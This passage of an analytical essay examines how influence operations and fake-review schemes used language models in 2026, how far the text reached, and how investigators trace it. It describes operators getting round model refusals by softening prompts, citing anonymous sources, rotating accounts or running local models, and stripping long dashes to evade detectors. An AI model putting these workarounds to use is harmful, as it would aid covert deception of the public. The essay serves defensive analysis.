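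The operation with the highest rating depended much less on generated text. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind the Social Research Center, a Russian front organisation in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this was the first category 5 operation the company had disrupted. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it to create fake leaked documents. But much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local employees, who did not know they were working for Russians.

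The table shows the ratings for 14 operations from 2026, counting the two Chinese campaigns as one.

| Category | Operations reported by Anthropic | Operations reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tweets praising a Kenyan minister | Posts on data centres and tariffs |
| 2 | The 70 fake news sites; an election platform aimed at Malaysia; an Iranian exile group's campaign | None |
| 3 | Iranian state propaganda; fake news videos in Bangladesh; a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | A Russian front institute; posts linked to Rybar, a Russian media network |
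| 4 | Radio scripts in the Central African Republic | Articles placed in Argentina; articles placed in Africa |
| 5 | None | The front organisation in Latin America |

A difference of one category may not mean much. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in category 3 because it had seen them on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. It put the Malaysian platform in category 2 on very similar evidence.

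These operations are also not a random sample. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. The company had already selected cases in 2025 because they clearly illustrated new trends, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025).

The selection of cases could make the campaigns' reach look smaller or larger than it is. A model's developer can ban an operation while it is still writing its material, so some of these campaigns might have found an audience if they had lasted longer. More skilful operators may never appear in a report, particularly if they run a model on their own computers. But a company that picks striking cases will probably overstate how ambitious typical misuse is.

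Some of the evidence comes from the operators, who have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic could not verify the millions of views that the Malaysian platform's dashboard showed for a senior official's account. Reports that staff write to a superior about their own campaigns are no more reliable. OpenAI checked some of these claims by looking for the campaigns online. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that placing stories in established media seemed to reach more people than posting from fake accounts.

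In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that influence operators had asked for help with articles, images and code, but that it had not found the resulting content in circulation and that none of these attempts had produced a breakthrough for a campaign. That assessment may be out of date. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by September Google was describing a shift in how influence operators, spies and criminals used AI tools.

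Counts that start from campaigns instead of AI accounts avoid some of these problems. The European Union's diplomatic service examined 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and found that 27% (about 146) involved AI, according to VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*. The figure includes synthetic audio and manipulated video as well as text. Investigators identified no AI in the rest, though well-edited machine text is easy to miss.

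### Whether text was ever the bottleneck

One view is that language models matter because they make propaganda cheap to produce. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak during the 2016 American election, with a team of 400 people. That is about 2.5 items per person per week, although many were memes or fake personas, which took more work than a tweet.

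One person can now produce much more propaganda than before. In Gaibandha, a rural district of Bangladesh, one operator wrote a program that prompted Claude to write 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, all favouring the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. The operator requested a "hot and aggressive" style, simple enough for villagers. Other software turned the text into videos and scheduled them on YouTube up to a month ahead.

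Models also remove mistakes that used to reveal foreign propagandists. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that accounts in Russia promoted. The operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, but their other material still contained mistakes. An article on the institute's website called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a translation program had left the Slavic word for "traffic light" untranslated. One of their Telegram channels, which posed as American, offered a "totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

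The opposing view is that deceivers have always had enough text but lack an audience. The case of the Burke Institute also supports this view. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. Copying text takes even less effort than generating it. The Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users without a modern language model.

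A user linked to Rybar asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Differences in text quality are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 2,600 to 1, because the same model wrote all the tweets from the same instructions. This comes close to a direct test of whether text quality determines reach, although the wording varied and nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random.

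Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* reports that Russian and Chinese propaganda accounts on X halved their number of posts between 2024 and 2026. Their posts did not get longer, and the number of active fake accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. If the effort of writing text had been the main constraint on propagandists, they should have started posting much more. The data cover one platform and only the accounts that the company recognised as fake, so they would miss any that AI helped to pass as ordinary users. Still, a flood of machine-written posts should have been visible, and the company did not find one.

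Older campaigns also struggled to find readers. CyberScoop reports that real users on Meta's platforms seldom shared the fake outlets set up by Doppelganger, a persistent Russian operation that experimented with AI-written news.

Some propagandists may not want to hide their use of AI. *Generative Propaganda*, a different study from Wack's despite the nearly identical title, used interviews with influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India, and with fact-checkers, journalists and officials there and in Taiwan. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and they often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. The study found that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor its main effect. However, people who knowingly deceive the public are less likely to agree to an interview, so the findings probably apply more to open campaigning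 than to covert operations.

The two views are largely compatible. Models save labour, which helps a lone operator more than a state that can already pay hundreds of staff. How many people see the text still depends mostly on followers, broadcasters and editors. Generated text can increase that reach indirectly by filling out a fake newspaper or institute until an editor takes it seriously, as DC Weekly's operators seem to have intended.

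Private conversations are an exception because they need no audience. People whom Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. Posing as him, they used the model to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. They also sent more than 30 contacts an invented news headline. They relied on the activist's stolen identity for trust and used the model to write replies that a small team would have struggled to write. Experiments have found conversations more persuasive than fixed messages, so this use may be more worrying than thousands of unread articles.

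### What blocking a model achieves

The offset argument depends on the assumption that deceivers could not easily get similar text elsewhere. A case that OpenAI reported in February 2026 is a fairly direct test of this assumption. In October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without the model's help.

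OpenAI found matching hashtags and cartoons online, some labelled as AI-generated but apparently not made with its models. The user's other documents mentioned hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operation's own computers. The campaign therefore went ahead despite the refusal, but it drew little attention even with access to other models. The most popular cartoon that OpenAI found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views, and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten each.

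Smaller operators depend more on a particular model, but many can work around a refusal. The operator in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The Malaysian platform's operators kept softening their wording until the model helped, and the Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts.

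### Fake reviews and AI-written reviews

There is no equivalent of these threat reports for reviews, and the available figures measure different things. In 2023, when chatbots had only recently become popular, the British government estimated that at least a tenth of product reviews were probably fake. People probably wrote most of those fake reviews, so the estimate is best read as a measure of the existing problem.

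Tripadvisor's separate counts of fraudulent and AI-generated reviews for 2024 are more useful. If the 2.7 million fraudulent reviews were about 8% of submissions, people submitted roughly 34 million reviews. The 214,000 that the company removed as AI-generated would then be about 0.6% of all submissions.

Even if all of those AI-generated reviews were dishonest, Tripadvisor found more than 12 other fraudulent reviews for each one. The true ratio could be lower, because some of the 2.7 million may also have been machine-written, and the company cannot count what it failed to detect. It could also be higher, because some of the 214,000 probably came from guests who had stayed at the hotel, though Tripadvisor's totals don't show how many.

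Outside researchers usually estimate the share of AI-written reviews by running a machine-text detector on a large sample. The share it flags is not the share that machines wrote. If the detector flags a share q of all reviews, catches a share s of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, the true share p is:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose that a detector flags 3% of reviews.

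| Machine-written reviews caught (s) | Human reviews wrongly flagged (f) | True machine-written share (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 0% |
| 90% | 1% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 14.6% |

The same 3% could therefore mean that machines wrote none of the reviews or about one in seven. The last row is plausible, because an earlier version of Pangram detected only about a fifth of Muse-Glimmer's rewritten abstracts. Short reviews are even harder to classify, so a detector's error rates on news articles or abstracts are a poor guide to those on a shopping site.

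Researchers can estimate f by running the detector on reviews from before 2020, nearly all of which people wrote. Estimating s is much harder because nobody knows which models reviewers use. Because s also changes when reviewers switch models, an apparent rise or fall in AI-written reviews may only reflect a change in what the detector recognises. The same applies to counts of machine-written news.

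Even a perfect detector of AI text would not show which of these reviews were fake. A platform could test whether AI-written reviews are more often dishonest, and by how much, by taking random samples of flagged and unflagged reviews and checking each reviewer's bookings, purchases and links to the seller. Outsiders lack the records to run this test, and the public removal counts can't replace them.

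In the Rytr case, the text generator's records showed how many reviews subscribers had generated, but not whether anyone had posted them.

Text generators probably pose a greater risk to sites that accept reviews without proof of purchase than to marketplaces that mark verified purchases. On those marketplaces, sellers often recruit real customers to write fake reviews. If a seller refunds a £20 product and pays the recruit £12 an hour for five minutes of writing, the writing costs £1 of the £21 total, so a free generator would cut the cost of a fake review by less than 5%. On sites that don't require proof of purchase, writing is a much larger part of the cost, and a generator also lets one person produce reviews that don't all sound alike.

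### How investigators find the fakes

There is little public evidence that platforms catch fake news or fake reviews with detectors trained on synthetic fakes. In the cases that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, investigators mostly relied on behaviour, technical traces and tips. Two of Anthropic's nine influence cases began with tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian operations in Africa, and the other from OpenAI. OpenAI began investigating the articles by Dr Godsin after a lead from Meta.

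On 11 September 2025, the 70 sites in the French network revealed their connection by publishing almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. They also shared one hosting setup. OpenAI found no trace of Dr Godsin in the University of Bergen's library or a Norwegian research database, and online researchers matched his photograph to a law student in St Petersburg. Facebook's page settings showed that a supposed Kenyan news page had once been called "Farmtown5". A text detector could have flagged the articles, but it could not have shown who was behind them or that the author was invented.

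Several operators already try to make their text look less machine-written. The Godsin user asked ChatGPT for articles in the style of a human journalist and without long dashes, which many readers associate with AI. Someone removed the dashes from an article that a Ghanaian website published, leaving a sentence garbled. These tricks are crude, and a good detector would probably still work despite them. But they show that operators think about detection, so tests on unedited text will overstate how well a detector works in practice.

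Companies that host a model have an advantage over any outside detector because they can compare suspicious posts with their model's output. OpenAI found exact matches between ChatGPT's output and posts on X and Telegram, and Anthropic matched a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, word for word. An exact match on a long text leaves almost no doubt about where the text came from. Investigators can also use the match to find the account that requested the text and the rest of that account's work. In the Burke Institute case, a few promotional posts led OpenAI to the whole institution.

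This defence disappears when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody then keeps a central record of its output. Publishing a generator like Grover gives defenders material for training detectors, but it also lets deceivers write without leaving a record, a drawback that the original offset argument leaves out. The cases above suggest that these records have been more useful than the training material.

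JD.com's JARVIS, the best-documented system in live use against fake reviews, needed no synthetic training data. The evidence that detectors trained on machine-written text work comes mostly from audits, such as one that used Pangram on American newspapers, where a mistaken label does not remove anyone's article. Platforms may also be using such detectors without announcing it, because a public description would help people evade them.
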